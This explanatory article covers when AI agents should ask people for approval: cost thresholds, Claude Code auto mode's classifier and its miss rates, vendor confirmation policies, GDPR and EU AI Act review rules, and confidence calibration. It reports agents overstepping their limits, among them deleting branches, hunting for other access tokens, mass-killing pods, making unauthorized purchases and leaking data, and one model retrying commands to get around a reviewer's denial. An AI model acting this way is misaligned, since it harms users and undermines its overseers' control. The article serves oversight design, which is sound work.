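This version ignores the option to wait and decide later. Shaikh simulated a small model that could hand tasks to a helper that was right 90% of the time. A handover cost 15% as much as an error, and each of 40 steps cost 0.2% as much. Under the formula, the model hands over when its chance of success is below a threshold that falls from about 83% to 75%. Its initial chance was 60%, so it handed over 62% of tasks after a single step. With the value of waiting included, the best threshold was about 2% at the start, rose to 8%, and jumped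 to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while the formula's policy handed over 68% and got 93.4% right, at a higher cost.

Waiting isn't always better. When Shaikh made each step ten times more expensive, the threshold stayed near 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% and then began to rise again. Shaikh withdrew an earlier version of the paper's claim that the threshold always rises during a run.

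The first test on real models used 257 short programming tasks. A small code model solved 62.3% of them alone, and a larger one solved 80.9%. When the small model handed a task to the larger one as soon as its estimate fell below a fixed threshold, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone. These early handovers came, on average, 29% of the way through an answer. Letting the small model finish each answer before deciding whether to hand over gave nearly the same accuracy as early handover, but used about 41% more tokens than the small model alone.

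Shaikh tested only one fixed threshold, so the theory's moving threshold remains untested on real models. The token count weights both models' tokens equally, though tokens from the larger model cost more to produce, which makes any policy that calls the larger model look better than it should. The helper was also a model that answered immediately, rather than a person with a queue of requests.

An agent that acts on the world can safely delay a question only while its steps are harmless. In the invoice task, the agent can put off its question while it checks the old branch for unmerged work, but it has to ask before the deletion, because the loss would be permanent. Shaikh's model has no irreversible steps, since a wrong answer carries the same penalty no matter when the small model gives up.

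Agents can also wait too long to ask for help when only time is at risk. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents faced obstacles they couldn't remove. After they had enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, they made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving the agents a tool for handing over to a person reduced these extra calls, but encouraging them to use it risked making them give up on faults they could have recovered from.

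### Does the answer depend on invented numbers?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their model treats both costs as known and fixed. In practice, a team may have no good reason to say that an error costs as much as 20 reviews rather than 12, and then a 95% threshold would be a guess.

Underestimating the harm of an error can lose a team more than overestimating it. Suppose an error is as bad as 20 reviews, so the right threshold is 95%. A team that guesses 10 sets the threshold at 90% and wrongly lets through actions rated 90% to 95% likely to be correct. It loses at most one review on each, because the expected harm is at most 2 reviews and asking would have taken 1. A team that guesses 40 asks needlessly about actions rated between 95% and 97.5%, and loses at most half a review on each. A team whose guess is ten times too low can lose 9 reviews on a single action, while one that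 guesses too high always loses less than one.

That seems to favour guessing high, but the number of affected actions also matters. Most of a coding agent's steps are routine, so a guess of 200 reviews, which puts the threshold at 99.5%, could turn a few questions a day into hundreds. If reviewers then become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers did after fifty prompts, the important reviews also get worse.

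*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the chosen penalty ratio. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions and set the penalty for letting through the most dangerous kind at 50 times that for a needless question. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, though Turan says a less extreme ratio would have changed this. The actions were also deliberately hard, and 83 of the 125 needed approval or had to be blocked. At 50 to 1, an agent should act without asking only if it is about 98% sure the action is safe, and few actions in such a set could meet that threshold.

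The burden a question puts on the user may matter less. *Ask Less, Ask Better* adds penalties for demanding or avoidable questions, and reports that the weights on these penalties made little difference to its main reductions in the attention required from users. That finding doesn't establish how much harm an error does.

A rough estimate of how bad an error would be is therefore good enough for many decisions. An agent that is 90% confident in an edit should go ahead whether a mistake would be as bad as 4 reviews or 6. An agent that is 99% confident should still ask before an action that could lose the branch, whether that loss would be as bad as 500 reviews or 2,000. The estimate matters most when the agent's usual confidence is close to the threshold. In that case, a team should test the rule with several plausible ratios before relying on it.

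The catch rate needs as much scrutiny as the error cost, because the threshold depends on their product, *h* × c_w. Assuming that reviewers catch 80% of errors when they actually catch 13.6% distorts the threshold as much as overstating the error cost almost sixfold. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of business agents, varied the assumed success rate of human review from 80% to 100%. That assumption did more than the agents' ability to determine how much of the range of reliability targets was within reach. A team can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors for reviewers to find, but it has no such test for the cost of a leaked file.

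## Picking out the steps that always need approval

A team that can't estimate exactly how much harm a leaked file would do may still know that the harm would be very large, and above a certain level the exact figure stops mattering. Suppose one mistake would be as bad as losing the time needed for 100,000 one-minute reviews, about ten months of one person's work. If the reviewer catches every mistake, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.999% sure. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 independent checks without an error. Few teams will ever check that many examples of one kind of action, and they would have to start again if they switched to a new model. Since the team can't tell whether the agent's error rate is low enough, it should have the agent ask every time, however confident the agent is.

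Always requiring approval for certain actions wastes little reviewer time if those actions are rare. Anthropic has estimated that only about 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, so requiring approval for all of them would add at most about eight reviews per thousand actions.

The rule still depends on the people who review the actions. If they caught harmful actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would approve more than 86% of the harmful actions sent to them. Some developers don't rely on human approval for the worst actions. OpenAI has o3 Operator, a web-browsing agent, refuse the highest-risk tasks. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

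### Four reasons to ask regardless of confidence

Rules of this kind usually require approval for actions that can't be undone, fall outside the scope the user granted, affect other people, or exceed a budget. Irreversibility matters because it makes a mistake more harmful. Scope matters even when the action would turn out well, as with the deployment that the developer had told the agent to hold. Three of the cases here are ones Anthropic has described, adapted from its internal log of agents' mistakes. The fourth, about money, is invented.

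| Reason to ask | Case | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Told to "clean up old branches", an agent picked out remote branches by a pattern and tried to delete them | Whether another copy of the work exists |
| Outside the granted scope | After a login error, an agent searched settings files for other access tokens | What the user granted, and for which task |
| Affects others | Told to "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Who owns the job |
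| Over budget | An agent with $100 to spend makes a fourth purchase of $30 | The running total |

A program can check a budget exactly, provided the limit applies to total spending. Otherwise, an agent could overspend through many $30 purchases that are each under the limit. A budget can also cap how many things one command may change. An agent at Anthropic tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A fixed limit of ten pods per command would also have stopped them.

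Scope and ownership are harder to check, because the information is often known only to a person or written in a sentence that no program can apply. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looks at the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language, in a file called CLAUDE.md. An automatic classifier estimated that the agent's built-in permission controls could enforce 6.9% of the 290 rules about authorization or approval. That is probably too high, because only about 35% of the classifier's claimed matches held up when two people checked a sample of the rules. The classifier tended to match a command or file path that a permission rule could block without accounting for the rest of the condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect.

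A team can instead have a model set the scope at the start of each task, granting only the permissions the task seems to need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares classifiers that do this. A small fine-tuned model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%, but it also granted more unneeded permissions. Tasks that lack a necessary permission fail if the system simply enforces the limits. A tight initial scope is much more tolerable when the agent can ask for more, because the mistake then takes one review to fix.

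### Why the same deletion can be harmless or disastrous

Whether a command is irreversible can depend on the circumstances, so a list of commands can't settle which actions are. The Git command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, meaning those not yet saved to the project's history, but if there are none, it discards nothing that matters. Anthropic now shows auto mode's classifier the repository's current status before a command like this runs. The classifier also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine in a team's private repository can be a leak in a public one.

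Backups lower the certainty an agent needs before acting without approval, though by less than people may expect. Suppose a database table would take 50,000 minutes to rebuild by hand but 10 minutes to restore from a backup. If the backup always worked, a wrong deletion would take as much time to fix as 10 one-minute reviews, so the agent could go ahead when it was more than 90% sure the deletion was right. If 2% of restores fail, the expected loss rises to about 1,010 minutes and the threshold to 99.9%. Regular tests that cut the failure rate to 0.1% would bring the loss down to about 60 minutes and the threshold to about 98%. An untested backup is therefore a poor reason to stop requiring approval, and a backup that the agent could delete in the same run is a worse one.

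An agent can often make a step reversible with less effort than a person would need to review it. In the invoice task, the agent could copy the old branch to an archive before deleting it, so that a mistake would take a minute to fix. It could also leave an email as a draft or rename a table instead of dropping it. Requiring approval only for deletions where no other copy exists would spare the developer the interruption that a rule covering every deletion would cause.

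Something other than the agent's own belief has to establish that the copy exists. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the reasons agents do damage, such as an agent wrongly assuming a branch is its own. The rule should therefore rely on a fact the surrounding software has looked up, like the Git status, and require approval whenever the lookup fails.

### What OpenAI and Google publish about confirmation

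OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes confirmation prompts before critical actions, partly because some of an agent's mistakes are hard to reverse. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained Operator's successor to ask before finalizing any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many apparent failures were test errors. For the most serious actions, the rate was 100% for payments and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

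These rates count only missed questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. A perfect score also means little without the number of cases, because 300 payments without a miss would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. The agent was less reliable at refusing than at asking. It was supposed to refuse account transfers and similar financial tasks, and did so in 89% of tests, compared with 98% for o3 Operator.

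When ChatGPT agent is logged in to an email or bank account through its visual browser, OpenAI also requires the user to watch. The agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Watching lets the user step in when the agent should ask for approval but doesn't, though it takes up their attention for the whole session.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the harm models cause rather than the questions they ask. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with email, project management and sales software, and deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. Every task could still be completed safely. Each model ran with and without a confirmation policy, meaning written instructions on when to pause for the user's approval. The table gives the rate of unwanted outcomes for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

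| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

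With the policy, Sol made about 80% fewer unauthorized transactions but leaked data only about 40% less often, plausibly because an agent can easily recognise a purchase, while a leak can happen in an ordinary-looking step such as filling in a form. The policy made little difference to Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful with consequential actions.

A written policy is also weaker than a fixed gate, because the model decides whether the policy applies to a step. That may be why Sol made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 7.4%, even though the policy requires approval for purchases.

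Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* describes a safety service outside the model that assesses each proposed action before the action runs. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) requires a person to confirm higher-risk actions, such as making payments, accessing health or financial records, sending messages and changing files. Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation, but the card does not report how often the system asks for confirmation when it should.

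According to Google's current documentation, *Computer use*, the service labels each action as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked, and the developer's software must act on the label. The documentation's basic sample program runs every proposed action without checking it, so developers need to add that check. There is also little independent evidence. According to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*, Google has published no research or red-team results (findings from deliberate attacks) to support its claims about training a newer model to resist hostile instructions.

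### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI or Google about how its automated reviewer works and how often it fails. In the invoice task, the agent first reads and searches the code. Auto mode allows these steps immediately because they use read-only tools from a fixed list. It also applies the user's own allow rules, except those broad enough to permit almost any command, such as one that allows every Python script. Those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

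Edits inside the project folder skip the check on the grounds that the developer can review them through version control. That reasoning holds for committed work but not for a draft that the agent overwrites before the developer has committed it.

Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows run immediately. For the rest, the second stage reviews the same input and reasons through the decision before answering. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

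Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

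In 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage removes about 810 false alarms. It also lets through about 10 more of every 100 actions that exceed the user's authorization. If one action in a thousand exceeds it, 10,000 actions would include ten of them, and the second stage would miss about one more. Using the second stage is worthwhile if that miss does less harm than about 800 false alarms. Anthropic says a false alarm usually means a single retry, so the second stage is worth using for most commands, but not for one that could wipe a production database. A team could keep the second stage for ordinary commands but send a person every irreversible or out-of-scope action that the first stage flags.

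The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only about 9 of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In April 2026, a test on a different workload of deliberately vague requests found far more misses. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The miss rate on Apollo's invented attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

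Some of the classifier's errors come from the information it is given. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's actions from the classifier's input. It also removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's authorization. When it removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the current design, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or made it up.

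The classifier interprets the user's words as narrowly as it does for force-pushing, so "can we fix this?" doesn't count as authorization. It also evaluates what a command does rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents. When the agent hands part of a task to another agent, a check runs at the handover, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's.

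Each block comes with an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. When an agent is running in the background with no user to ask, Claude Code ends the run after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty mistaken blocks. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, it would take about 235. The limit catches an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions, but it doesn't prevent a harmful action that the classifier allows.

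OpenAI tested whether agents accept a refusal from Auto-review, the automated reviewer in its coding agent Codex. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. OpenAI reports that Astra never did. It created the test after it had finished training Astra.

Auto mode has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for the Team plan and advised people to use it in isolated environments. In August 2026 it became the default on most subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators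 will get an email before the change reaches them.

Users can still choose another mode, but Claude Code ignores any auto mode setting in a project's settings file. Otherwise, a developer who downloads a stranger's code could get looser rules without choosing them.

### Testing whether a reviewer respects permission

Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent, so it is important to test permission separately from danger. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) does this by keeping the action the same and changing only the evidence that someone had authorized it. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after a manager withdraws the delegation. Three security experts labelled every version of the 50 scenarios. Each scenario has two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a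 reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets exactly half right.

Two of eight automated reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 versions kept for testing. They were Qwen3.5-27B, a general model from Alibaba, and Safeguard, an open model that OpenAI built to apply written policies. Another reviewer, designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, so recognising dangerous content evidently did little to help it notice a missing permission.

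The researchers also found that an automated reviewer can block many actions because it is malfunctioning. They asked a smaller Qwen model to list the policy requirements and the evidence before deciding. It blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of them only because the software couldn't read its reply. It let through 10 of the 80 permitted actions. When the researchers forced the reply into a fixed format, the model still blocked every forbidden action and let through 71 of the permitted ones. A team that measures its automated reviewer should count unreadable replies separately from refusals, and retry them or send them to a person.

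A second reviewer helped or hurt depending on the first. On 1,215 requests taken from two open-source authorization systems, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. When Safeguard checked its approvals, it caught that error but also refused 171 permitted requests. If a team sent everything Safeguard refused to a person, that person would review 172 requests to stop one error, which is worthwhile only if the error is at least as bad as the burden of 172 reviews. When Qwen3.5-27B instead checked the smaller model's approvals, it removed 260 of 261 wrong ones and refused only 8 permitted requests.

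The study tested single decisions and didn't include auto mode's classifier, so it can't show how often auto mode gets permission wrong. It does suggest a cheaper check for companies that already keep their permissions in an authorization system. The agent's software should look up those permissions there and leave the model to judge the ones that exist only in people's instructions. The two authorization systems in the study answered all 1,215 requests correctly, but only because their rules defined the correct answers.

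### Reviews that the law requires

Some decisions need a person even if the agent is certain and correct. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human step in. If they ask for a human, the agent has to escalate the case, however confident it is.

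This limits what selective escalation can do for a bank. Suppose its agent refuses 950 loan applications by itself and passes 50 uncertain ones to a loan officer. The bank then needs an exception for the 950 or an officer who reviews each one. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review doesn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

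Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It requires their makers to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. People who oversee a system must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a bank could use selective escalation. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows some exemptions for policing and border control.

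These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk requirements, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". It moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Singapore's guidance for finance leaves more to each bank. Pan writes in The Business Times that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, in its guidelines, urges institutions to match their controls to their risks and the scale of their AI use. The Authority's framework for AI agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, adds guidance on how a bank can authorize an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person. Pan suggests that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgment.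 He says the relevant factors are customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, and argues that banks should review their escalation points as agents take on new tasks.

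## Getting a confidence estimate from an agent

For actions that no law or fixed rule sends to a person, the decision to ask depends on an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. The estimate should be calibrated, and it should also rank the agent's failures below its successes. The agent that rated all ten actions at 90% could not rank them because it gave them all the same score. A signal can also rank actions well without being calibrated.

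### Ranking against calibration

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 28. Two signals, A and B, each rate 20 of the tasks lower than the other 80.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the lowest 20 tasks | 60% | 90% |
| Failures among those 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Stated confidence in the other 80 tasks | 75% | 99% |
| Failures among those 80 | 20 | 10 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated, because 12 of the 20 tasks it rates lowest succeed, as do 60 of the other 80. Signal B is badly overconfident, since only 2 of the 20 tasks it rates at 90% succeed. But if a team has time to review 20 tasks, signal B is more useful. The 20 tasks it rates lowest include 18 failures, compared with 8 for signal A and 5 or 6 for a random 20.

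Suppose the team judges an error to be as bad as 5 reviews, and the reviewer catches every error. The agent should then ask for review when its confidence is below 80%. With signal A it asks about all 100 tasks, as a fixed approval gate would. With signal B it never asks, and the 28 failures do as much harm as 140 reviews. Now suppose the team learns from past results that tasks signal B rates at 90% succeed only 10% of the time, and those it rates at 99% succeed 87.5% of the time. After correcting for this, the same threshold sends only the 20 lowest-rated tasks for review. The total falls to the equivalent of 70 reviews, 20 for the reviews and 50 for the ten failures that get through.

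A team with a fixed number of reviews therefore needs only a good ranking, while a team that derives its threshold from costs also needs calibration. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra cost of acting on an imperfect estimate, based on how badly calibrated the estimate is. Ranking matters more when choosing between signals, because a team can correct poor calibration afterwards, as the next section explains, but no such correction can separate the 20 failures and 60 successes mixed together under signal A.

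Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Signal A scores 0.56 and signal B scores 0.81. For calibration, they use the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across bands of similar confidence. It is 0 for signal A and about 0.25 for signal B.

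### Where the estimate can come from

The simplest method is to show the model the record of its run and ask whether the run succeeded. This works with any model and takes one extra call. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested it with five models on 478 tasks in which an agent uses software tools over several turns, for example to handle an airline's customer requests. One version uses the probability the model gives to the answer "True" as the confidence estimate. On the airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, depending on the model. A score of 0.23 means that the model was usually more confident in its failures than in its successes. These figures are rough because there were only 50 airline tasks.

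Frequently asking an agent how confident it is may also distract it slightly. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of five models on five benchmarks, average task success was 28.6% with the simplest method of reporting confidence and 27.0% with the most elaborate.

Token probabilities can provide a confidence estimate without extra model calls. A language model assigns a probability to each candidate token, and low probabilities for the tokens it chose may mean the agent is unsure of the action. The team needs an interface that exposes these probabilities, and it has to decide how to combine them over a run. That choice can reverse the ranking. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. Of the 240 combinations Bouchard and Chauhan tried, 91 ranked worse than chance.

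Differences in wording can also make a model seem less certain than it is. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" even when it is certain of the answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out they are across the groups. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all groups. Ten answers that all mean Paris give 0, and five for Paris with five for Lyon give 1. Actions are harder to group, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences.

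Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times and compared the tools the agent used, or had a second model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the extra runs use a lot of compute. The method also fails when an agent is consistently wrong. On telecom tasks that one model solved only 11% of the time, the second model mostly compared failed runs with each other, and the AUROC fell to 0.34.

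| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.69 |
| Same actions across repeated runs | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Same final message across repeated runs | Three runs and six calls to a small model | 0.60 |
| Same outcome, as judged by a second model | Three runs and three calls | 0.69 |

These averages use the best version of each signal for each model and task set, chosen after seeing the results, so a team that has to choose in advance should expect worse performance.

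An agent working on a live system also can't check its consistency by repeating an action such as deleting a branch. It would need a sandbox, or it could sample its next action several times without carrying any of them out. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the second option with one model on the airline tasks, and the AUROC was at most 0.59.

A separate verifier can read the agent's work and estimate how likely it is to be right. In Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a reviewing agent examined each finished patch (a proposed change to the code) and could search the project but not run its tests. An ordinary review cost $0.23 per patch, and one told to look for bugs cost $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a plausible one-line patch was correct, but the patch was wrong. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed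 that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%.

A verifier can also be a small trained model. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) trains one on recorded coding runs to predict whether the agent's code will run without errors, and blocks the step when the predicted chance is too low. Code that runs can still do the wrong thing, so the estimate covers only part of what a reviewer would check.

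A probe estimates confidence from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The team needs access to those numbers, for example by running the model itself. This rules out most commercial models. A probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, but building one requires past runs with known outcomes. Tests can easily overstate a probe's accuracy because steps from the same run resemble each other. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC was 0.997 when steps from one run could appear in both the data used to build the probe and the test data. In the main tests, which kept runs apart, it was about 0.6 for judging steps.

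From the agent's log, a short program can count signs of trouble that don't depend on the model's opinion, such as failing tests, a command repeated with the same error, or a long stretch without progress. These signs won't reveal errors that no test covers, and they often appear only after the agent has wasted time or done damage.

The number of steps alone can help predict failure, since long runs often fail. Lin and colleagues found that the stated confidence of four models, in runs of up to 50 steps, did not consistently beat an estimate based on the step number alone. Multiplying the confidence of every step can also produce a score that reflects run length, because each factor is below 1 and long runs score low however well the steps went. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* replaced the real confidences with random numbers, and the signal still detected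 failures, though the effect was small on one benchmark. A team should check that its signal beats a step counter before adopting it.

### Why a long run is harder to judge than an answer

A person can check the answer to a factual question immediately, but a coding agent may work for 15 minutes before anyone can test whether it succeeded. That gives only one success or failure to learn from for dozens of steps, with no clear way to tell which step caused a failure.

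Early mistakes also affect later judgments. If the agent in the invoice task takes "tidy up afterwards" to mean deleting old branches, every later step can look right under that reading. Lin and colleagues show why accurate estimates for each step aren't enough to give an accurate estimate for the whole run. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the agent rates both correctly. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

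Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives too low an estimate for the whole task when early errors cause later ones. Agents' estimates are usually too high, so the main fault must lie in the confidence they assign to each step.

Checking for predictable drift can reveal that fault without any outcome data. Shaikh shows that a correctly updated estimate, averaged over many runs, should be the same at every stage, because the good and bad news cancel out. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to judge runs in progress, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The agent solved 27% of the tasks. Estimates fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 points on those it failed, so the drop didn't identify the failures. A rule that escalated whenever confidence fell would have interrupted almost every run.

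The agent also tends to overrate its own finished work. Before a model attempted a change to a web browser, it estimated a 45% chance of success and named the detail it was likely to get wrong. After reading the finished patch, the same model estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Using a different model as the judge doesn't reliably help. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than it rated Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

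### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour and colleagues' main test used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. The same model attempted each task and estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before starting | Estimate after an ordinary review | Estimate after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
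| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far above the true rate, and the estimates also ranked tasks poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64. For all three models, estimates made before starting work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

If a team accepted every patch rated 70% or higher and sent the rest to a person, that person would receive 28% of the failed patches using estimates from an ordinary review, and 55% using estimates from a bug hunt. Part of that improvement comes from a general drop in estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt lowered the estimate by about 11 points on correct patches and 12 on wrong ones, so the person would also receive more correct patches.

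A standard statistical correction cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, well below the bug hunt's 0.30. But the correction keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Much like signal A in the example, the corrected estimates are accurate but barely help a team choose what to review.

Asking several models would not have exposed the problem. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

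In Barkan, Black and Sourbut's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software fixes, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

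In another experiment, models could accept or decline nine coding jobs in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. They stayed overconfident even after seeing their own failures. Their choices made sense given their estimates of success, which suggests better estimates would lead to better decisions about when to proceed.

Newer models aren't reliably better at judging themselves. On 1,140 short programming tasks, newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

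More capable models have appeared since these tests, and the gap between their confidence and their success rate may be smaller simply because they solve more tasks. A model that always gives an estimate of 75% stops looking overconfident once it solves 75% of its tasks, even though its estimates don't show which tasks it will fail. A team that tests a new model should therefore check whether its estimates are higher for the tasks it solves than for those it fails, as well as whether the average estimate matches its success rate.

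### Handing over to a stronger computer-use agent

Wang and colleagues built LEASH for agents that operate a desktop computer. A small open model starts each task and hands over to Claude Opus 5 when its activations resemble those from its past failures. They first ran the small model on 99 separate tasks and recorded its activations at the end of each task description and each action. A new state's score is its squared distance from the average successful state minus its squared distance from the average failed one, adjusted for how the activations vary together, so a higher score means the state is closer to the failures relative to the successes.

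LEASH checks the score once before the work starts and again after every action. The thresholds come from a budget, so it doesn't need to turn scores into probabilities. The researchers set them to hand over half of the tasks, a quarter of them at the start. They tested four small models on 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work.

| Small model | Success alone | Same share handed over at random | Success with LEASH | Share handed over |
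|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42% | 60% | 67% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37% | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Nemotron-3 | 45% | 55% | 66% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 63% | 70% | 51% |

Opus 5 alone solved 73% of the tasks at $0.51 each. With Qwen3.5, LEASH matched that for $0.41.

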